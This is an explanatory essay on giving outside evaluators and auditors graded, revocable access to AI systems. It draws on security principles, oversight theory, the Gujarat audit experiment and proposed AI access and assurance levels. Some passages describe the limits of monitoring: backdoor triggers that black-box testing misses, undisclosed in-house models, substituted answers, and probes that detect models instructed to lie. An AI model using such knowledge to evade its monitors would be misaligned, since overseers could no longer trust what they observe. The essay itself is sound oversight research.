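# Graded and revocable access for outside monitors of AI systems

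## What it means to give an outside monitor limited access

Companies that build advanced AI systems make claims about them, for instance that a model refuses to help with weapons or that staff tested it thoroughly before release. An outside monitor is any person or organization that checks a company's AI systems and is not under the company's control. A monitor that tests models is usually called an evaluator, and one that verifies claims against a standard is called an auditor. Both depend on the company for nearly all their evidence, which comes from the models, the logs of what the models did, and the staff who know what happened.

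So the company under inspection controls the monitor's access. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, wrote that outsiders are often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer acts on its stated principles, and they called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, still listed outside access to models as an unsolved problem. They also warned that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping those systems secure. That worry is reasonable, because an evaluator can lose a laptop, employ someone who later joins a competitor, or publish a finding that also serves as instructions for misuse. But the company can also shut the evaluator out, and it faces little consequence if nobody else notices.

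Limited access is an attempt to live with both dangers. It means replacing the question "does the monitor get in?" with several smaller ones.

### The parts of an access grant

An access grant is a permission with six parts: who holds it, what material it covers, what the holder may do with that material, for what purpose, until when, and what the holder may publish. The material and the actions together make up its scope. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out terms that engineers still use. It defines a permission as one particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file differs from permission to change it.

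The following grant is an invented example, written out in full. Its numbers only show the kind of thing a real agreement would have to settle.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | Four named employees of the evaluator, each with a separate account. They may not share their access or pass it to subcontractors. |
| Material | One unreleased model, in the version that the company intends to sell, with its misuse filters switched off. Also the logs of that model's work inside the company during September. |
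| Actions | The holders may send the model up to two million prompts and keep the answers. They may read and search the logs on a company machine but may not copy them. They may not retrain the model. |
| Purpose | To find out whether the model, while doing software tasks, takes actions that its users did not authorise. |
| Expiry | Sixty days after the first login. If the company ends access sooner, it must give a written reason, which the evaluator may publish. |
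| Publication | The evaluator may publish its methods, its findings and a description of the access it had. The company has ten working days to request redaction (removal before publication) of trade secrets or of details that would help an attacker. The evaluator marks every redaction. The company may not alter the conclusions. |

The first row names people because a log is of little use if forty employees share one password. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the holder of a permission as the unit of accountability, and they use "propagation" to mean one holder authorising another. Without a rule on propagation, access can pass to people the company has never heard of.

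Software mostly cannot enforce limits on the purpose for which someone uses their access. Someone who searches the logs for unauthorised actions may type the same commands as someone who searches them for the company's product plans. It helps to have a rule that the holder must follow before getting in, such as stating a reason to a person who can refuse, and a later review of who read what. The 1975 paper calls such a rule a prescript, and it is meant to allow human judgement about whether the holder needs the access.

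The last row matters more than its position suggests, because an evaluator who finds something dangerous but isn't allowed to publish it can tell only the company, which may already know.

### Grading: more of what?

An outside monitor's access can vary in at least four ways: the material it can see, the actions it can take, the time it has, and its freedom to publish. The material can range from a model's outputs alone (black-box access) to its weights and internal activations (white-box access). A change in one of the four doesn't imply a change in the others.

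One evaluator might be allowed to inspect a model's weights for two days and publish nothing, while another sees only outputs but for a year, and may publish whatever it finds. Neither has more access than the other. Grants of access form a partial order, in which one grant exceeds another only if it is at least as generous on every scale and more generous on at least one. With three settings on each of four scales, there are 81 possible grants, but a sequence of levels in which each adds something and removes nothing can include at most nine of them. Whoever draws up a scheme of numbered access levels is therefore always choosing which grants to include. It is worth checking which scale stays the same at higher levels. Publication seems the most likely, since a company that controls what an evaluator may say can share a great deal of material with little risk of embarrassment.

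### Taking access back

Revocation means ending a grant before it expires. Who can do it depends on how the controls work. In computing, Saltzer and Schroeder call controls discretionary when the creator of an object can change who has access to it. A company that gives an evaluator a login on its own servers has this kind of control, because it made the model and can switch off the login at any time. Under what Saltzer and Schroeder call self control, each authorisation contains its own list of who may change it. An access agreement could copy this by requiring, for example, an independent third party's consent before the company ends a grant early. The company would still run the servers and could cut off access without that consent, but doing so would break the agreement.

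Revocation also stops only future access, however the terms are drafted. An evaluator who has memorised a training method or copied a file still has it after the account is closed. Companies therefore have to guard against leaks while the monitor has access, for example by requiring monitors to read material on company machines and by banning copying.

A monitor whose access is revoked keeps its notes and its memory, but these soon go out of date, because findings about one version of a model may not hold for the next version the company trains. Revocation therefore greatly limits a monitor that needs to see next month's model, though it does little about a leak that has already happened.

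### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The 1975 paper lists eight design principles for secure systems, two of which apply directly to outside monitors. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen password, and leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when something goes wrong. An evaluator testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests needs the model's answers but has no obvious need for its weights.

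Least privilege works well when everybody knows in advance what the job requires, but an investigator trying to find out why a model misbehaved cannot list beforehand which logs will matter. If the company decides what is "necessary", it can use least privilege as a respectable reason for handing over very little. American intelligence oversight offers a precedent. In *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, Grossman and Simon (2008) quote former Senator Mike DeWine on how the agencies treated his colleagues: "[t]hey answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions." One remedy is to let the investigator request more access as the work goes on, and to have somebody other than the company rule on disputed requests.

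Fail-safe defaults is the principle that nobody has access unless a rule explicitly grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it by comparing what happens when an administrator makes a mistake. If the administrator forgets to put a legitimate user on the list of permitted people, that user complains and the administrator fixes the list. If the system instead lets in everyone except those on a list of banned people, and the administrator leaves an intruder off that list, the mistake may go unnoticed because the intruder won't report it.

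"Safe" here means safe for the information, which creates a problem for outside monitoring. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter by and insiders may use only in an emergency. Keeping the door shut protects the stock, but customers need it to open in a fire. Makers of electric locks use separate terms for these two kinds of safety. "Fail-secure" locks stay locked in a power cut, while "fail-safe" locks release.

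A security team and a regulator could both insist on "fail-safe" access and want opposite things. Suppose an outside evaluator is watching live while a company runs a new model on long tasks with internet access, and the login server breaks. For security, the company should close the evaluator's session, since it can no longer tell who is using it. But that is the wrong result for oversight, because it leaves a risky activity running with nobody outside watching.

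Closing the monitor's access during a fault leaves the activity unwatched only if the activity continues. The company can prevent this by pausing the run whenever the monitor loses sight of it. But then every outage stops work, and anyone who can cut the monitor's connection, including an attacker, can halt the company's research. A less disruptive back-up is a tamper-proof recorder that keeps running through the outage, which the monitor reads afterwards. That is probably enough where harm builds slowly or people can undo it, but not enough where the damage takes minutes. Hospitals face a related problem, and many use an emergency override that lets staff bypass a restriction but logs the bypass, which somebody reviews later.

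### Who can dismiss whom

An outside monitor usually acts for somebody else. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), written for the United States Congress, defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of agencies and their programmes. Oversight becomes delegated when those with an interest in it hand that work to others. For AI, the full chain would run from the public to a regulator, then to an auditor, and then to the company.

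Economists and political scientists study such chains as principal–agent problems. (Here "principal" means the party that delegates, not the holder of a permission, as it does in computer security.) Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process* that a principal gives a task to an agent but cannot watch the agent perfectly, because watching is expensive or impossible. The agent can then slack or pursue its own ends, and the principal may never find out. Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) describes accountability as a relationship in which the agent has to answer to the principal under a system of rewards and sanctions. In politics the main sanction is loss of office, so the natural way to test any link in the chain is to ask who can dismiss whom.

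| Link | Power to dismiss |
|---|---|
| Public and regulator | Voters can remove an elected government, which can often replace the head of a regulator. Voters cannot dismiss the regulator directly. |
| Regulator and auditor | A regulator can strike off an auditor if the law requires auditors to hold a licence. Without such a law it has no hold over the auditor. |
| Auditor and company | The auditor cannot dismiss the company's managers. It can refuse to confirm their claims and, if its grant allows, publish the refusal. Where the company hired the auditor, the company can dismiss the auditor. |

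If a company can dismiss its auditor and no regulator licenses the auditor, the company has power over the auditor that is meant to check it. By Cameron and Gordon's test, that auditor is accountable to the company, even if it claims to serve the public.

Scholars have long disputed how much a chain like this can achieve. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes expert bureaucrats will systematically mislead legislators and concludes that delegation amounts to abdication. Another camp points to the extensive use of oversight and assumes that it is sufficient. Le Bihan and Landa (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, model the harder case of several layers, in which the principal at the top is uninformed and the overseers in between are themselves agents who must spend effort or resources to learn anything. They find that principals can still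 improve the agent's performance. This is mildly encouraging, but their hierarchies run from agency staff up through ministers to voters, where the inspected party can rarely dismiss the inspector.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer also has to decide when to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named the two main answers, and the Congressional Research Service's manual still has a heading for them. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to watch for violations. It sets up rules that give them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and then acts on their complaints.

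According to Magazinnik's summary, the 1984 article argues that legislators will prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take a lot of resources, and many find nothing that voters care about. Responding to an alarm takes Congress few resources and earns a constituent's gratitude. Because the prospect of an alarm can deter misconduct, agencies may remain under control even when Congress looks idle.

For AI, a patrol is an evaluator testing each new model before release, and an alarm is a complaint from a user, a customer or an employee. The argument for relying on alarms assumes that someone outside can notice a problem. Grossman and Simon show what happens in intelligence, where hardly anyone can. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch nearly everything else the federal government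 does. Newspaper reporters exposed the failings at the Walter Reed military hospital, but the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping came under full congressional scrutiny only after officials leaked it to the *New York Times*.

AI companies fall between hospitals and spy agencies in how much outsiders can see and report. Many people use a released model, and any of them can report a bad answer. A model that a company runs only on its own premises has no outside users, so oversight depends on either regular inspections or employees who are willing to report problems.

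Even where outsiders can see what is happening, their complaints are biased. Cameron and Gordon discuss work by Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits, where clients protest when an official wrongly denies them benefits but keep quiet when an official wrongly grants them. The same should hold for AI models. Users will complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but not when it helps them commit a crime. Outsiders can also raise too many alarms. In a study of American courts by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, a dissenting judge whose views are too extreme signals trouble so often that the Supreme Court may stop listening.

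Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections also bears on the publication clause of an access grant. Warnings from an incumbent's challenger can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls them fake, and voters often ignore them. An evaluator who may publish a conclusion but none of the evidence for it is in much the same position, because the company can dismiss the conclusion just by denying it.

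## Who appoints and pays the monitor: the Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. In principal–agent terms, the principal is the public or a regulator, who wants the truth, but the company being audited chooses the agent and pays the fee. The company can hire a different auditor next year without ever asking for a false report, and auditors who understand this will compete for work by being lenient. They can also charge less, because an auditor who has decided the result in advance can skip the measurements.

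It is hard to prove that an auditor's report is dishonest, because doing so requires knowing what an honest auditor would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of factories in Gujarat, India. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed who appointed and paid the auditors at about half the plants, then sent other people to measure the pollution again.

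### The old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To guard against conflicts of interest, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

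The safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a formal review. Industry later asked the court to scrap the scheme, arguing that the board ignored the reports, but the court refused.

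### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old rules as a control group.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose. | The researchers assigned one at random, and the plant had to accept it. |
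| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it had negotiated. | A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. |
| Repeat measurements | Auditors faced very little checking. | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced. |
| Reward for accuracy | None. | None in the first year. In the second, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. |

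The rest of the experiment depended on repeat measurements, or back-checks. College staff measured the same pollutants at the same places in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the staff to a sample of control plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both sets of rules.

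### Reports and emissions

Under the old rules, the auditors' figures were badly wrong. For particulates in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of control plants above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors reported figures just under the limit even for some very clean plants, probably because writing down such a figure was cheaper than measuring.

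Across all pollutants, auditors reported nearly 85% of control-group readings as within the limit, while back-checks found that 56% were. Duflo and colleagues treat the 29-percentage-point difference as the rate of false reports of compliance. The new rules cut that rate by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

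The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work, so better auditors choosing the better-paid work cannot fully explain the pattern. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

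Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in emissions. The effect may be smaller, because a few very dirty control plants account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers think those readings are genuine because the plants had records of violations. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

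The way the board punished violations explains that last result. Readings less than one and a half times the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnected power supply in under 10% of cases, while readings above ten times the limit did so in over 70%. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an honest report, and they made nearly all of the reductions in pollution.

The reform had no clear effect on whether plants submitted an audit at all. Roughly three in ten failed to do so each year, a problem that more honest auditing could not fix. The researchers saw signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were among those that failed to submit.

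### Which part did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work. Plants under the new rules got all three together, and the sample was too small to test them one at a time.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but it began for every auditor in the scheme at the same time, so the estimate depends on estimating the trend correctly. There is weaker evidence that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check.

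Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can pocket the extra money. With back-checks alone, plants that choose their own auditors still have reason to prefer lenient ones. Random assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. This economic reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

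An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of appointment. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts, until a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the law's other provisions took effect at once, while the draw began in each town only when its current auditor's term ended, which allowed a comparison between towns that had switched and towns that had not. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that random assignment improved towns' surpluses and debt repayments, with larger effects where mayors had previously been most likely to capture their auditors. The effects also grew with the auditor's expertise, so independence may help less when the auditor knows little. The study measured towns' finances, which are only indirect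 evidence of their auditors' honesty.

### From trial to law

Gujarat kept the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study, the pollution board approved random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the board's officials nor the audit firms can influence who audits which plant. J-PAL adds that the plants pay a fixed price for their audits. The inspected party can therefore fund the audit, provided that it can't choose the auditor, bargain over the fee or withhold payment after a bad report.

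India's national rules are less clear about who appoints the auditor. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment in one rule, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business behind the project) among an auditor's tasks. The rules forbid auditors to have financial interests in the businesses they audit, and leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. In March 2026, the National Productivity Council, a government body, became the agency that certifies and supervises the auditors. Moving the power to appoint auditors helps only if the new holder is also independent. In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Debadityo Sinha, who leads work on climate and ecosystems at the organisation Vidhi Legal, warned that an agency overseeing auditors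 could give in to pressure from industry or government.

### Audits on the audited party's terms

Gujarat's old arrangement was a common one. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit systems, mostly American, to learn what might work for algorithms. Ten are third-party systems, meaning the auditor is formally separate from the audited party and its customers. In six of these, including those for financial statements, children's products and organic labels, the audited party selects and pays a private auditor. In the other four, such as nursing-home inspections, a public agency does the auditing. None of the ten uses private auditors appointed by someone other than the audited party, which is the arrangement the Gujarat experiment tried.

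All six systems with company-paid auditors require accreditation, and two also make auditors rotate between clients. Gujarat had versions of both safeguards before 2009 and its auditors still reported false figures, so neither safeguard makes up for letting the audited party choose its auditor.

Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company checking itself if the audited party picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Their examples are two vendors of hiring software. Pymetrics helped to frame the questions in an audit of its own product. HireVue commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and handled all public communication of the results. An honest auditor in that position could still end up answering only the questions that the company was happy to have asked. Paying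 the auditor independently would not fix this, because the restriction comes from the access the company grants.

The argument is tentative, and the comparison describes the systems' design without measuring their performance. But other research that Raji and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with an oversight board to discipline auditors who break the rules.

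### A fund for AI evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes one version of such a fund. Leading AI companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million or so per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. This would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own evaluator, as Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture.

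The fund's weakness is that companies contribute voluntarily. A company that dislikes the fund's choice of evaluators can stop paying, and if several stop together, they can force the fund to close. A compulsory levy, like the fee Gujarat's plants must pay, would prevent this. Philanthropy is the current stopgap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support the field. Government money would free evaluators from depending on the companies, but they might then hesitate to criticise a model that the government wants to use.

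### When nobody can measure again

The evidence from Gujarat supports four principles for delegated oversight. Someone other than the inspected party should appoint the monitor, the monitor's pay should not depend on pleasing that party, someone should check the monitor's work, and someone with power should have to act on the monitor's findings. The obvious objection to applying these principles to AI is that no instrument can measure whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas a second team can remeasure a factory's smoke.

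This objection does little to weaken the case for independent appointment. An evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient whether or not anyone can check the answer, and a vague question leaves more room for leniency. Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all following a standard procedure. AI evaluators differ in skill and in how much evidence they want before they call a model dangerous, so the verdict could depend on which evaluator was assigned. An independent body could instead choose evaluators for their competence, or appoint two with different methods. It could also keep them in place for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors who need a long time to learn a client's business.

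Paying monitors a flat fee from a central fund removes a reason to please the company but gives them no reason to work hard. In Gujarat, the threat of a back-check gave auditors that reason. If nobody can tell a careful judgement from a careless one, the fund could end up paying generously for careless work.

So a lot depends on how far anyone can check the evaluators, and the objection is partly right about that. Much of an evaluator's work is repeatable. A second evaluator can send the same prompts to the same version of a model, or read the same logs, and a saved model, unlike a factory's waste water, doesn't change between visits. But repeating a test can't settle whether the results justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. A Gujarat-style bonus for matching a second opinion on that conclusion would do harm, because evaluators would learn to predict one another's views.

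Theoretical work by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues cite, offers a substitute in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. For AI, an overseer could plant a flaw in a test model, or a suspicious episode in a set of logs, and see whether the evaluator finds it. This would expose an evaluator who wasn't really looking, but it would reveal much less about the evaluator's ability to spot dangers nobody has thought of yet.

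Getting authorities to act on audit findings is difficult even where measurement is easy. Cuneo, Lederluis and Vannutelli argue in *Government Audits* that an audit's value depends partly on whether the government can punish the abuse it uncovers. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the pollution board in the Indian state of Bihar, told Mongabay India that auditors can report violations but the authorities have to act on them. A numerical limit can trigger a penalty for pollution, but a company will dispute a contested judgement about AI risk, and the regulator may wait for certainty that never comes. A workable duty to act would therefore begin when the evaluator reports a risk, whether or not anyone has proved the report right. The company might have to answer in writing by a deadline, and the regulator might have to decide whether to intervene and publish its reasons. These steps are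 milder than cutting off a factory's electricity, but nobody has to measure the risk first.

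## How much access an evaluator needs: proposed levels and measured effects

Even an evaluator with a secure income and no fear of dismissal can report only what it can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it, and days rather than weeks to work. How much more they need depends on what they are trying to find out. Most of the debate has rested on argument, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effect of access in three simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

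### Three kinds of access to a model

A language model turns a prompt into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, 40 to 80 of them in the models that Goyal and colleagues tested. Each layer transforms the numbers using weights, which the company set during training. The numbers a layer produces for a particular prompt are its activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score (a logit), converts these into probabilities, picks a word and starts again.

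An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads the model's responses. This access can include much more than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box a version of the model without safety training, a switch that turns off the misuse filters, and a view of the chain of thought (the working a model writes out before its answer). If a model refuses to write code for breaking into a server, an evaluator can use a version that doesn't refuse to find out whether the model is capable of writing it. But nobody can try every prompt. If someone has trained a backdoor into the model that makes it misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, an evaluator who never types that phrase won't see the misbehavior.

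Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each word. Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question once in 500 attempts. An evaluator who reads 100 replies has about an 82% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely it is. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

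White-box access lets an evaluator read all of a model's activations and change them while the model runs. For example, an evaluator might look for a pattern of activations that accompanies lying, then suppress it and see whether the answers change. The company can provide this access through an API, an interface that passes requests to the company's own servers, without handing over a copy of the weights.

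Experts define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues treat logits as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists them alongside black-box access at the lowest level of its scale. A company and an evaluator could sign an agreement for "black-box access" and mean different things by it, so it is safer for an access grant to list the tools by name.

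### Levels of access and the word "appropriate"

Charnock and colleagues separate model access from two other things an evaluator needs: time and information about the model. Test results are hard to interpret without that information. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) may contain an instruction not to answer. An evaluator who has read the system prompt can often tell which explanation is right.

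They then combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, including versions from different stages of training and a version without safety training; chain of thought; control of the filters | Word probabilities; fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | All activations and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
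| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data; system prompt; the company's assertions about its own tests; safety measures and how well the filters perform | Detailed test methods; settings and tool configurations | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; data used in safety training; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
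| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |
| Term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The terms in the last row come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. A company may meet the standard through best practice (what providers already accept), the state of the art, which goes further, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3 based on their own interpretation. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and expect to revise the levels as practice changes.

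A standard based on what companies already do would stay low if they all gave little access. Charnock and colleagues partly avoid this by drawing on more specific passages of the Code, such as its figure of at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the white-box access described in AL3 on a model whose weights were private.

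None of the three levels covers publication, so they describe what an evaluator can examine but not a whole access grant.

### Levels of confidence in a conclusion

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company rather than how much access the auditor has. More access usually raises that confidence, but the levels differ mainly in what the auditor still has to take on trust.

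| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with black-box access and selected documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews; the auditor repeats some of the company's tests | That the areas it sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
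| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a means of evasion unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

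An evaluator could have AL3 access to a model and still provide little assurance about the company that made it. Even if the evaluator studies the model's activations for two months and finds nothing wrong, the company may be running a second model in-house that it never mentioned, and studying the first model won't reveal it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. AAL-3 auditors would look for an undisclosed model through compute accounting, which means checking the computing power a company used against the training runs it declared.

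The scale also distinguishes between detecting carelessness and detecting fraud. An AAL-2 auditor can discover that staff skipped a required step before a release, because the records won't match the interviews. It would probably miss a sustained effort to conceal something, which is mainly left to the two higher levels to detect. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company must pay for the audit, consistent with the lesson from Gujarat.

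Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Both scales draw on expert judgement and experience in other industries. Neither paper measures how many more problems an evaluator would find by moving up a level.

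### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an evaluator needs for particular audit tasks. They varied how much of a model's internals the evaluator could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had to analyse the results. They simulated the evaluator with a probe, a small neural network that learns to do the audit from examples with known answers, and used the number of adjustable values in the probe as a proxy for computing capacity.

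The researchers trained a probe for every combination of the three resources and tested it on cases it hadn't seen. They then looked for different combinations that gave equally good audits. If an evaluator with many queries and no inside access does as well as one with few queries and full access, a company that wants to protect its secrets can offer more queries instead. It can't make that substitution if no number of queries closes the gap.

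Access mattered least in the fairness audit. The aim was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small artificial models with gaps of various sizes, then used the probe to estimate each gap with between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the models' hidden layers (the ones between input and output) reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

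This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs. The evaluator's main problem is having too few outputs, and looking inside the model doesn't make the sample larger. With 50 applicants from each group and approval rates near one half, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.10. Four times as many applicants would halve it.

### Catching a substituted answer

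The second audit assumed a dishonest company. When the evaluator asks how the model would treat one applicant, the company sends back the model's answer for a different one. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to detect by choosing a second applicant who resembled the first but got the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe had to classify each answer as honest or substituted.

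They scored the detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector gives every answer a suspicion score, and its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two dishonest answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the detector ranks three of the four dishonest-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect detector gets 1.

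If only one answer in a thousand is dishonest, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not measure the share of flagged answers that are actually dishonest.

When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" doesn't indicate which applicant it belongs to. Averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05. That last layer probably helps because it retains more detail about the applicant. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

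These figures depend on how carefully the company cheats. In a variation, the researchers substituted the nearest applicant who had the opposite answer, regardless of the model's confidence. Such applicants were borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

An evaluator that runs the model directly has a simpler defence, because it can calculate the answer to its own query. It then has to confirm that this is the model the company sells. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors check this by using statistical signatures to compare the two.

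### Trading transcripts for access: lie detection

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights and 24 billion to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Some system prompts instruct the model to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

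The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
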